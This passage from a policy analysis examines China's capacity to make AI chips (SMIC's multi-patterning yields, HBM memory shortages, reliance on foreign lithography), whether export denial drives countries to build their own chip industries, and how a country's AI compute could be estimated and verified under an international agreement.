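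The makers of the Chinese-made DUV machine have published no figures for its speed or alignment, so outsiders can't tell how far it falls short of ASML's current machines. UDN's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色* reports that it may need several years of testing and adjustment to be as productive as an equivalent ASML machine. SMIC still depends on ASML for volume production.

China's established lithography company, SMEE, sells machines in quantity, but for older chips. In November 2026 it presented a new range that uses longer wavelengths of light and no water layer. Chinese logic and memory plants already use these machines, and SMEE says they have processed more than 10 million wafers, according to iXBT. This has given SMEE useful experience in building reliable equipment, but the machines cannot print the finest layers of an AI processor.

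### How does SMIC make advanced chips without EUV?

SMIC makes advanced chips on ASML's immersion DUV machines by multi-patterning. If a design has parallel lines too close together for DUV light to print clearly, SMIC can split alternate lines between two masks. It prints and etches the lines from one mask, coats the wafer again, and prints the other lines in the gaps.

Another version of the method needs fewer exposures. The chipmaker prints widely spaced lines, grows a thin film on both sides of each one, and removes the original lines. The remaining film forms twice as many lines at half the spacing. Doing this twice gives four lines for each one printed and is called quadruple patterning. American Affairs credits SMIC's progress since 2022 partly to this technique.

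Both versions add steps, and every step can damage a chip. A particle may land on it, the etch may go too deep, or a line may be slightly off target. If a chip has to go through 30 extra steps and has a 99% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all is 0.99^30, or about 74%. At 98% per step, it falls to about 55%.

Defects ruin a larger share of AI processors than of phone chips because AI processors are larger. If defects fall at random across the wafer, a chip with four times the area will have four times as many on average. If 74% of the small chips work, only about 30% of the large ones would (0.74 to the fourth power). These numbers are illustrative, and real factories do somewhat better with large chips by switching off faulty sections and selling those chips at a lower specification.

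SMIC does not seem to have solved the problem. American Affairs describes its yields for Huawei's advanced designs as low and inconsistent, which fits the estimates of as little as 20% that Fedasiuk and Torres cite for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. Huawei's Ascend AI processors are especially difficult because they need large, complex dies. (A die is the piece of silicon cut from the wafer.)

It is unclear how much 5-nanometre production there is. Tom's Hardware says that SMIC used its newest process, called N+3, for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. American Affairs found no clear evidence of commercial 5-nanometre production in dismantled products as of early 2026, and reports rumours that some such chips really came from TSMC through intermediaries. In any case, the Kirin 9030 Pro performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone when it was launched, according to an analysis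 cited by Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

SMIC's more dependable output is at 7 nanometres, a level TSMC reached in 2018. MERICS's *Semiconductors* therefore puts SMIC roughly five years behind TSMC, measured from TSMC's first 7-nanometre chips to SMIC's own. The gap has probably grown since, because SMIC still makes most of its advanced chips at about this level while its competitors have moved on to 2 nanometres.

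### How many AI chips can China make?

SMIC appears to have enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, split evenly between two plants in Shanghai. American Affairs estimates total Chinese capacity could be close to 100,000 a month by the end of 2026, with some of it coming from Hua Hong and from Huawei's own new plants.

The survey uses an estimate from the analyst TP Huang of three million AI chips a year, based on 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies on each. It calls this an upper bound for Huawei and all the smaller Chinese designers together. But at that rate, 100,000 wafers a month would give 36 million dies a year, so the estimate makes sense only if AI chips take up about one advanced wafer in twelve. SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone processors, which would need some of the other wafers. The survey acknowledges that the number could be much higher if SMIC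 used all its advanced tools for AI chips.

The analyst's assumption of thirty good dies per wafer also implies a low yield. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of 650 square millimetres, a plausible size for a large AI processor, so thirty good dies would mean a yield of just under 40%. This estimate is rough, and the implied yield would be lower if the dies were smaller.

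Huawei's share of the total is harder to estimate because the company is privately held and guards its production figures, and because Beijing has pressed SMIC to give it most of the advanced capacity. Huawei's own plants in Shenzhen and Dongguan could add to its output, but American Affairs expected them to struggle with 14-nanometre chips in 2026, before they could attempt 7-nanometre chips at a commercial yield. The survey doubts an August 2025 Financial Times report that China aimed to triple its output of AI chips, because that figure depended on those plants contributing soon.

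This evidence suggests that Huawei makes AI chips in large numbers, though probably well under three million a year, and cannot make as many as its customers want. Yu said in September that China's advanced chipmaking capacity was just about enough for Huawei's phones but could not keep up with demand, which includes demand for Ascend chips.

### Why memory may be the tighter limit

SMIC could increase the supply of AI processors by making fewer phone chips, but China has no similar reserve of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. Huawei designs and ships its own HBM but does not say who makes it.

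CXMT is the most advanced Chinese memory maker. In late October it expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, and it had sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers. Only 20–30% of its chips met their specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. Samsung had already expanded sales of HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

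The low yield comes largely from stacking. CXMT has to drill vertical connections through each stack, then align and bond the layers. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* reports about 3,000 connections and yields of 25–30% for CXMT's older eight-layer HBM3. One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of eight layers had an 85% chance of being good, only 27% of stacks would work, while at 95% the figure would be 66%. CXMT now loses most of the stacks it makes, but a moderate improvement in each layer could bring it much closer to SK Hynix.

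China's difficulty is with HBM rather than ordinary memory. CXMT has three large plants, each able to process around 100,000 wafers a month, and is building more. It also made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, so it can afford to lose money on HBM for a while. American Affairs warns that forecasts often equate wafer capacity with HBM output, even though a company may lack the equipment to assemble stacks, or its stacks may fail a customer's tests. Its survey rates the prospects of CXMT's domestic rivals even lower. YMTC, which makes storage chips, is only beginning to learn how to make DRAM.

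Imported stockpiles of HBM have partly filled the gap, but they are probably running down. If each die needed four stacks, full production of three million dies a year would use 12 million stacks, and the seven million that Samsung shipped in December 2024 would be gone in seven months. The stock could last longer, because Chinese companies had bought other HBM before the controls and may have used it more slowly than this. But the calculation suggests that the stock cannot support high output for years.

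High prices also suggest a shortage of HBM. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the usual price for it through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production. CXMT's decision to go ahead despite such a poor yield makes sense if its customers will pay almost any price.

Memory is therefore more likely than logic to limit China's output of AI chips in the next year or so. This could change quickly if CXMT's yield rises, and SMIC's yield would then become the main limit again.

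### What does China still need from abroad?

Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese chip plants bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Their share passed 40% for etching and depositing thin films, but it was only 18% for lithography, and most of those machines were for older chips or packaging. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to be roughly 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2028. Such percentages can be misleading because a plant can't make chips without a lithography machine, even if it has Chinese tools for every other step.

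China prints all of its advanced logic chips on ASML machines, and the Chinese replacements contain foreign parts. Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly has projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources think the lenses came from the second-hand market in China, which cannot supply large numbers. A Huawei-backed company is working on substitutes. The lasers for immersion DUV come mainly from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and from Gigaphoton of Japan, and the Chinese company RSLaser is still trying to match them.

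Japan supplies many of the other critical components. Supplier delays have limited Aishengna to about five machines in 2026, and its 2027 target depends on a domestic supply of parts that doesn't exist yet. The Japanese government could therefore slow China's DUV program by controlling component exports, even after ASML has lost the Chinese market for complete machines.

The leading Chinese chipmakers also depend on ASML's servicing, which the MATCH Act would ban. They have prepared by hiring independent engineers and repairing older machines with grey-market parts. They could probably keep some machines running this way, using parts from other machines, but with a smaller fleet and lower yields.

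Foreign suppliers therefore have more leverage over China's existing output than its growing number of domestic tools suggests. They could reduce that output within a few years by withholding parts and maintenance, without waiting for China's chips to become obsolete. But this leverage shrinks each time China replaces an old machine that needs ASML's help with a fully domestic one, even if the new machine is worse.

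### How does China's total computing power compare?

Chips made in China are only part of the country's supply. Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips they bought legally, smuggled chips, and computing power they rent abroad. MUFG's note puts China's share of the world's frontier AI compute at 15% and the American share at about 75%.

That ratio could be wrong in either direction, depending on how the estimate treats rented chips. The Institute for Progress expects remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026:

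- If the 15% already includes rented chips, China has only about 11% at home, and the American share is nearly seven times as large.
- If the 15% leaves them out, Chinese companies really use about 20% of the world's total. If American companies own all the rented chips, their remaining 70% is three and a half times as large.

A range of 3.5 to 7 is still too narrow, because it combines two estimates without accounting for the uncertainty in either. Smuggling adds more uncertainty because nobody has measured it well. But the error would have to be very large for China to be level with the United States.

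The comparison may also make domestic production look stronger than it is. MERICS thought that sales of Nvidia's H200 could relieve China's shortage of computing power in the short term, but those sales have since stopped. If the United States also enforces its new limits on remote access, Chinese AI companies will have to rely more on Chinese chips while their makers are short of memory.

Three million AI chips a year would still be enough to run many AI services and train capable models, but not for the training run on tens of millions of H100s that Belfield thought possible by 2030. Even if each Chinese chip were as good as an H100 and China saved them all for that run, collecting enough would take several years at the present ceiling. The premise of a long delay therefore holds fairly well for a country that wants to lead in AI. But China has already shown that a country can build up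 a large supply of adequate chips within a few years if it bought the chipmaking machines before suppliers stopped selling them.

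## Does denial cause countries to build their own chip industries?

China's chip industry has grown quickly since foreign suppliers began to restrict it, and many people conclude that the restrictions drove the growth. Sastry and colleagues argue that keeping AI chips from China strengthens the economic case for a supply chain without American technology, and could eventually produce a completely separate one. *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, predicts that the bans will push China to develop its own AI chips more effectively and so weaken American leadership in AI. If that is right, each new restriction reduces the power suppliers have to impose later ones.

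China's program to build its own chip industry is older than the controls, so denial did not cause it to begin. FDD (2025), from a Washington think tank that supports the controls, points out that Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, five years before the United States blacklisted Huawei. The controls may still have sped the program up or slowed it down, but to know which, we would need to know how it would have developed if China had always been able to buy freely.

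### How can denial both speed up and slow down a program?

Denial gives a government a reason to spend more on its own chip industry, and it gives domestic suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought better foreign products. But it also takes away tools, parts and expert help that domestic firms need to learn. Because these work against each other, the overall effect on the industry's progress can differ from one stage of the supply chain to the next.

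China probably had enough money to build its own chip industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding for the effort, which began in 2014. China planned for its firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. The third phase of the national chip fund came after the 2022 export controls, but the first two came before them, so Beijing might have funded the third anyway.

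Customers were harder for Chinese toolmakers to find. According to CSIS, they had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls, despite years of state support, because Chinese chip plants preferred foreign machines. This made sense for each plant, since buying a Chinese etching tool meant accepting more defects, while most of the benefit went to the toolmaker, which learned how to improve its product. After 2022, the plants also had to consider that their American suppliers might stop delivering. By 2025, the Chinese toolmakers' share had passed the official target of 30%.

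CSIS concludes that the controls got Chinese customers to buy what Chinese suppliers were developing, which decades of industrial policy had failed to do. The timing supports this, since the subsidies began eight years before sales took off. But a Chinese ministry also reportedly told telecoms operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and it might have done so even without the controls.

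Denial is not enough to create an industry. Chinese toolmakers made the least progress in lithography, where denial was strictest, and the most in etching and thin-film deposition, where they already had products that a plant could use. New customers can help a company improve a mediocre machine, but Chinese toolmakers had no EUV machine to sell.

China still cannot make logic chips much beyond the 7-nanometre class in quantity, which is the clearest effect of the loss of tools. CSIS also notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, the first decline in several years. That is weak evidence, because the main controls arrived in October, after most of the year's output.

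### What do studies of individual companies show?

One way to estimate the effect of denial is to compare Chinese companies that the United States blacklisted with those it did not. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found 732 separate Chinese organisations on three American export control lists. They could match 92 of these to a commercial database that records which companies supply which, with data up to the third quarter of 2023.

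The study uses a stacked difference-in-differences design. For each round of listings, it measures how the listed companies changed from three years before to three years after, then subtracts the change over the same years in companies that were never listed or were listed only later. Each round has its own comparison group, and the study combines the results across rounds. Chinese companies in the comparison groups also had to be buying from American suppliers.

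The regression coefficients imply the following changes for a listed Chinese company, relative to the others:

| Outcome | Change after listing |
|---|---|
| American suppliers lost | 70–76% more |
| New Chinese suppliers | 49–60% more |
| Chinese share of all suppliers | Up by about a third |
| American share of all suppliers | Down by 25–28% |
| Total number of suppliers | No significant change |

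Listed companies thus replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. They also seem to have bought more from America's allies, since their suppliers there had 14–17% more revenue afterwards. ASML's 2023 sales fit this pattern.

American companies that had a blacklisted customer also ended 50–75% more of their relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the blacklist, perhaps because they feared that these customers would resell the goods or be listed next. They also took on about 40% fewer new Chinese customers. (The paper's text gives 60–68%, but this seems to come from dropping the minus sign on its coefficients.) This gave many Chinese companies a reason to look for domestic suppliers even though no rule named them.

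This is good evidence that denial creates domestic customers, but it doesn't show that those customers got equally good products. The database counts relationships, so a new cable supplier counts as much as a new processor supplier. Most of the listed companies were in telecoms, transport and electronic equipment, and most of the data predate the 2022 controls on chipmaking. The estimates may also be too low, because unlisted companies that switched suppliers out of fear are in the comparison group. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the listed companies were already diverging from the rest, which makes it less likely that Washington simply picked companies that were about to switch anyway.

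The evidence on patents and profits is less favorable for the new suppliers' customers. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, used patents from both countries to measure how far their technologies had separated. As the separation grew, Chinese companies patented more but earned less. SCCEI's *How Does "Decoupling" Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a Stanford brief on an earlier version, adds that patents rose first, and that productivity and market value fell after two to three years. The brief attributes this to "reinventing the wheel". A company that has to develop something it could once buy will file patents in the process, so a rise in patents can reflect waste as well as progress.

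American sanctions hurt the listed Chinese companies and the customers who depended on them. But Han and colleagues found that the listed companies' suppliers became more productive and produced more original inventions. When the United States blacklisted the chipmaker SMIC, for example, SMIC lost tools it needed, while Chinese toolmakers gained its business and the chance to test their machines in its factories. Controls can therefore hold back China's chip output for years while improving the suppliers it will need later.

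### Can stricter controls make the target stronger?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a 2026 game-theoretic model by Jiho Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls can backfire. A much simpler game, with different equations, shows how this can happen.

The supplier moves first and chooses how strict to be, from *s* = 0 (open trade) to *s* = 1 (a total ban). The buyer can then import chips and get computing worth *V*(1 − *s*). Or it can pay a cost *F* to build its own industry, which gives it computing worth *D*. It will build if

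*D* − *F* > *V*(1 − *s*).

Suppose that *V* is 100, *D* is 60 and *F* is 30. The buyer then builds its own industry once *s* passes 0.7. Tightening the controls to that point cuts the buyer's computing from 100 to 30, but if the supplier tightens them further, the buyer builds and has 60. A total ban therefore leaves the buyer with twice as much computing as a partial ban with *s* at 0.7.

The result depends on three assumptions, and China's case strains all of them:

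- The buyer would not build under open trade. China had already started, so stricter controls could not trigger a decision that it had made in 2014, though they could still affect how much it spent.
- The controls do not change what it costs to build. Controls on chipmaking tools do exactly that. If they raise *F* from 30 to 60, the buyer gains nothing by building even under a total ban.
- The buyer trusts mild controls to stay mild. A buyer that expects them to tighten will start building well before *s* reaches 0.7.

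A ban on chips is therefore more likely to backfire if the buyer can still import chipmaking machines. For years after China lost access to the best AI processors, it could still buy immersion DUV machines. The game also gives some support to the opposite policy of selling chips while withholding tools, but only if the buyer believes the sales will continue.

Other models reach different conclusions because they describe the problem differently. Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, argues that a sanction at a chokepoint encourages less productive companies to enter the market. Unless nearly all the old and new companies cooperate, the sanction fails, helping foreign companies and hurting domestic ones. This is plausible for memory or etching tools, where new companies can enter, but less so for EUV, where high prices have not produced a second seller. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over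 China’s Head* uses a model in which the United States also moves first, but emphasises how the US lead in chips lets it force difficult choices on China. Estimating how much a substitute costs to build requires evidence from actual cases, which these models don't provide.

### What happened after earlier denials?

South Korea offers the closest comparison, because two of the denied goods were materials for making chips. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began to require individual licences for three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for EUV; and a plastic film for displays. With government support, Korean companies were making more of their own high-purity hydrogen fluoride within about a year. Photoresist was harder, and Korean chipmakers kept buying most of it from Japanese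 companies, some of it through a plant in Belgium. Japan lifted the curbs in March 2023. The South Korean government had the same reason to replace all three materials, but progress depended on how hard each was to make.

China's restrictions on rare earths suggest that a chokepoint may not disappear quickly. In 2010 China cut its export quotas by about 40%, and shipments to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute at sea. Laura Alfaro and her co-authors found in 2025 that the restrictions led to a surge of innovation and higher exports outside China in industries that use rare earths heavily. But these companies were learning to use the materials better, which is easier than replacing Chinese refineries. Prices fell again after 2011, and Molycorp, which owned the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Japan kept supporting an Australian producer, Lynas, and reduced its dependence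 on China, but China could still use rare earths against the United States and Europe in 2025.

In the late 1980s India wanted to buy a powerful Cray supercomputer, but the United States would sell it only a weaker model for weather forecasting. In 1988 India set up a research centre to build its own, and the centre unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The machine combined many small processors from the British company Inmos, so India had replaced the product it was denied with other imports, although Indians still tell this as a story of successful defiance. India went on building supercomputers from foreign chips.

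American export controls on satellites drew a response from an ally. In 1999 the United States began to regulate commercial satellites and their parts as weapons, after two American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, then sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, so that customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets. In 2013 some of the parts turned out to have been under American control after all, and the company stopped selling the satellites. By then Congress had voted to relax the rules. Biden's officials worried that foreign chip toolmakers would respond in the same way, by removing American components.

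The Soviet Union faced the longest denial. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its partners restricted exports through a committee called CoCom. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" of a significant effect on Soviet technology. It is therefore hard to say that the controls either held the Soviet Union back or spurred it on, especially since central planning also had large effects. The Soviets could also buy some of what they were refused. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the CoCom rules by selling them advanced milling machines, which helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Such smuggling weakens a control in the short run, but it also gives the target less reason to build a replacement.

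Denial failed most clearly with encryption software. The United States once restricted it as a munition, but according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge anyway, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Software can be copied without a factory, so this case is more relevant to published AI models than to chips.

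These cases are a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember a denial that provoked a national project than one that a government accepted, so we can't use them to estimate how often denial leads to a domestic industry. They are more useful for explaining why some efforts went further than others. Targets did well when the denied good was fairly simple, or when they could build a substitute from parts that others would still sell them. Private substitutes often lost their market when the original supplier started selling cheaply again, but government-backed ones lasted longer.

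### When is a technology simple enough for denial to fail?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, asked whether denial causes countries to build their own gas centrifuges in a 2014 article, "The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes". A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, leaving the gas near the centre with a slightly higher share of the lighter atoms that a reactor or bomb needs. One machine separates very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them.

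Governments have tried for decades to keep centrifuge technology from spreading. Kemp examined the history of centrifuge programs in twenty countries and argued that most had not depended on foreign help, and that small teams with fairly modest equipment could build a basic machine. He concluded that governments could not rely on export controls to prevent proliferation and should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons or choose to do without them.

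Centrifuges are easy to replace for several reasons, almost none of which apply to EUV lithography. The basic centrifuge design has been public since about 1960, and a competent workshop can make a crude version, but no workshop could build an ASML machine from a published design. A country can also make up for poor centrifuges by using more of them, whereas a thousand lithography machines that misalign the pattern won't produce one working chip.

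The goal is different too. A bomb needs the same enriched uranium as it did in 1945, and a state may be satisfied with enough for a few bombs. By the time a country succeeds in copying today's best chips, the leading chipmakers will be producing better ones.

AI chips resemble centrifuges more than chipmaking machines do. A data centre can compensate for weak processors by connecting more of them, although it will use more electricity and lose time passing data between them. SMIC's multi-patterning is a similar workaround. Kemp's argument therefore suggests that denial will fail first for chips, then for DUV machines, and last for EUV machines. China's progress so far has followed this order.

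The comparison with centrifuges can't show that EUV will stay out of reach. Centrifuges once looked difficult too, and a state that doesn't need to make a profit can tolerate an EUV machine that ASML's customers would reject. But Kemp found that small countries could build centrifuges without much help, and nothing in the history of EUV suggests they could do the same with EUV machines.

### What are third countries building?

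India, the European Union, the Gulf states and Brazil all have chip plans, but these mostly aim for a place in the existing supply chain.

India launched its Semiconductor Mission in December 2021 with about $10 billion in funding. The largest project is a plant in Gujarat that the Indian company Tata is building with Taiwan's Powerchip, which will make chips on 28-nanometre and older processes. Micron is packaging memory chips in the same state. The Tata plant needs foreign lithography machines and process technology, so it will make India more useful to its suppliers but not independent of them. India's plan to design its own AI processors is more ambitious, but they would still have to be made in a leading-edge factory abroad.

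Europe's Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. It followed a shortage that had stopped European car factories. The best-known project is in Dresden, where TSMC owns 70% of a new plant and three European companies own 10% each. The plant will make chips for cars and industry at 12 nanometres and above, not AI processors.

The Gulf states have put far more money into buying AI chips and building data centres than into making chips. Saudi Arabia has a program to attract chip-design companies, which would still rely on foreign manufacturers. Brazil has Ceitec, a small state-owned company that makes simple chips for things like identification tags. One government decided to close it and the next reversed the decision in 2023, but neither expected it to compete with TSMC.

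None of these programs is an attempt to copy EUV. The Indian, European and Brazilian ones began before the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, so denial of AI chips can't have started them. Denial could still change their direction. A government that had been content to package chips for Micron might decide, after losing unrestricted access to Nvidia processors, that it needed a processor with no American technology. It might find it quicker to turn to Huawei than to build its own supply chain.

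### Is the motive resentment, fear or profit?

A government may pay for a domestic chip industry because it resents being told what it can buy, fears that its supplies will be cut off, or wants the jobs and exports. Suppliers might reduce the resentment by making the process fairer, but that would not dissuade a country that wants TSMC's profits.

Ministers' speeches are poor evidence of why a government wants its own chip industry, and what the government chooses to fund is better evidence. A minister who wants factories for commercial reasons can win support by complaining about foreign domination, while one who fears losing supplies may keep quiet to avoid alarming investors.

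Resentment should be strong just after a rule is announced and fade as the consequences of defiance become clear. In South Korea in 2019, consumers boycotted Japanese beer and clothing, but chipmakers kept buying Japanese photoresist because they needed it. A government that fears being cut off will pay for worse domestic products even after foreign supplies return. One that wants profits will welcome foreign partners, choose products it can sell abroad, and close plants that lose money. By these signs, the motive for Europe's plant in Dresden and India's in Gujarat seems to be mostly profit, with some fear of shortages. Resentment is unlikely to be the main motive, because both governments invited foreign suppliers in as owners.

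In January 2026, the United States agreed to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. Chinese companies were short of computing power, so if they had been building their own chips only because they could not buy better ones, Beijing should have welcomed the sales. According to CSIS, it encouraged companies to avoid American processors "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning a cap on imports. This looks like fear of a future cut-off, but it could also be ordinary protection for Huawei. A government protecting Huawei's sales would limit only imports of chips that Huawei can match, while one worried about dependence would limit better chips too.

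Whatever Beijing's motive, its response suggests that removing a control does not undo its effects. Chinese companies have found new suppliers, and the government has seen how quickly access can disappear. Resuming sales may come several years too late to stop a rival industry.

There is almost no evidence yet for third countries. The Diffusion Rule could have provided some, because it capped chip imports for 17 members of the EU but not for the other ten. If denial drives chip programs, the capped members would have raised their spending on them more than the others. But the US abandoned the rule within four months, before it had limited anyone's purchases.

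The rule of November 2026 may give a better answer, since it requires licences for Malaysia and Thailand but not for Vietnam or the Philippines. Researchers could compare what these governments spend on chips over the next few years, allowing for plans that predate the rule. Malaysia, for example, adopted a national semiconductor strategy in 2024, and agreed in March 2025 to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. A larger budget for that strategy would probably reflect commercial ambition. But if Malaysia began to pay extra for processors without American technology while it could still buy Nvidia's under licence, fear or resentment of the licence would explain that much better.

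## Can a country's AI chips be counted if it refuses to cooperate?

When a government replaces imported AI chips with domestic ones, the new chips don't appear in foreign suppliers' records. Those records help outsiders estimate how much computing a country has, and without a rough estimate they can't tell whether it is keeping to a limit on AI computing.

### What do suppliers' records show?

Several companies keep records of every exported AI chip. TSMC knows how many of Nvidia's dies worked, the memory makers know how many stacks they shipped, and Nvidia and the server makers know who bought the finished products. Investigators can add up a country's purchases over several years, then correct for chips that have worn out, left the country or arrived by another route.

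The last correction is large for China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. But sales records limit this error, because smugglers can't divert more chips than Nvidia has sold.

If SMIC makes a processor for Huawei and adds Chinese memory, no foreign company has a record of it. SMIC has its own records, but Beijing can order it to keep them secret. Outsiders then have to estimate the number of chips from what they know about the factory.

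### How far off could an estimate be?

Suppose a factory starts 5,000 wafers a month and each wafer has room for 60 dies. That makes 3.6 million candidate dies a year. Outsiders know only that the yield is between 20% and 50%, so the factory produces between 720,000 and 1.8 million working dies. If each processor uses two dies, the country gets between 360,000 and 900,000 processors a year.

The supply of memory can narrow this range. Suppose each processor needs eight stacks of HBM, and the country has only 2 million stacks, all imported. It can then finish at most 250,000 processors, however many dies it makes. This ceiling is lower than the bottom of the first range, and outsiders can calculate it from the memory makers' sales without knowing the factory's yield.

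The ceiling disappears once the country makes its own memory. Suppose a domestic plant replaces the imports and can assemble 10 million stacks a year, of which between 20% and 70% work. That would supply 250,000 to 875,000 processors. This range is wider than the estimate that ignored memory, and outsiders now have to guess two secret yields instead of one.

These numbers are invented, but analysts estimate China's real output in much the same way. China's stock of imported HBM is shrinking as CXMT learns to make more. Sales of chipmaking machines provide a similar check. If outsiders know how many ASML machines a country has, they can estimate the most wafers it could process. This works only until the country starts using lithography machines of its own.

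A small percentage error can still leave a lot of computing power uncounted. If outsiders estimated a country's stock at 900,000 AI chips and the estimate was too low by 5%, they would have missed about 45,000 chips, enough for a large AI cluster.

### What can outsiders learn without permission?

Satellites can find the largest data centres. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues point out that a site this big gives off a lot of heat and needs heavy electrical equipment that shows up in satellite images. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

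Electricity use gives a rough idea of how many processors a site holds. If each processor needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a building drawing 100 megawatts could be running about 50,000 to 71,000 of them. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study measures how often it would raise a false alarm. It could also miss smaller training runs. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts.

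Spies, intercepted messages and hacked computers could reveal what satellites can't see, such as a factory's yield. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that such intelligence work may succeed without the inspected country's cooperation. But other governments have trouble checking the results. If an agency won't reveal its source, they have to trust it, which may be hard for a country that already thinks the rules are unfair.

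Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be to international inspectors looking for clusters of various sizes. The ratings are their own judgements and assume that an agreement is in force. The second column shows which methods would still be available if the country refused to cooperate.

| Method | Available without cooperation? | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
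| Satellite and aerial images | Mostly | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| Electricity monitoring | In part | Very useful | Not useful | Not useful |
| Sales records | For imported chips | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | In part | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | No | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

Baker and colleagues are less confident about satellite images, which they treat as a supplement to other methods because a state determined to hide a data centre could probably do so. They add that hiding one would cost more and involve more people, any of whom might reveal it.

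### What do inspectors have to enter a building to check?

An exact inventory requires access to the racks, because a half-empty building can look much like a full one from outside. Inspectors need to read the chips' serial numbers and compare them with the owner's list.

Inspectors also need access to find out what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check without revealing the operator's secrets. In one, the operator declares how it trained a model, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on computers they trust. If their results differ from the declared ones, the declaration may be false. In another, sensors measure how hard the chips are working. If a cluster did 100 units of computing and the declared jobs explain only 70, the operator has to account for the other 30.

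Cloud companies already hold data such as their customers' chip-hours and network traffic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software has identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work. A government that refuses verification can also forbid its cloud companies to share the data.

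Military sites are the hardest to open to inspectors. A government may have good reasons to keep foreigners out of a base even if no forbidden AI training happens there. Scher and colleagues would allow automated monitoring to replace some physical access at such sites. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent by letting each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but both had signed treaties that allowed it.

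Nuclear inspectors who find a discrepancy may also be unable to measure it if the country refuses them access. In the early 1990s, the IAEA suspected that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared and asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had good reason to think the declaration was wrong, but could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had left out.

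### What would countries agree to under Scher's scheme?

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce these limits, inspectors would track nearly all AI chips from the factory onwards.

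Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Members would have 120 days to find their clusters and register each chip's type and location, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips through production, starting with the manufacture of logic and HBM, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In member countries, production records would replace the estimates of yield.

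The draft also allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each one by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by allowing both countries to gather their own intelligence and giving them all the information the inspectors collect.

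Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that don't join. They would need permission to sell non-members other chips made at 28 nanometres or below. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring, although members might later forbid that too. The draft encourages but doesn't require members to look for dangerous AI work in non-member countries. If a non-member seemed to be building a forbidden system, members could use sanctions and eventually more forceful measures to disrupt it.

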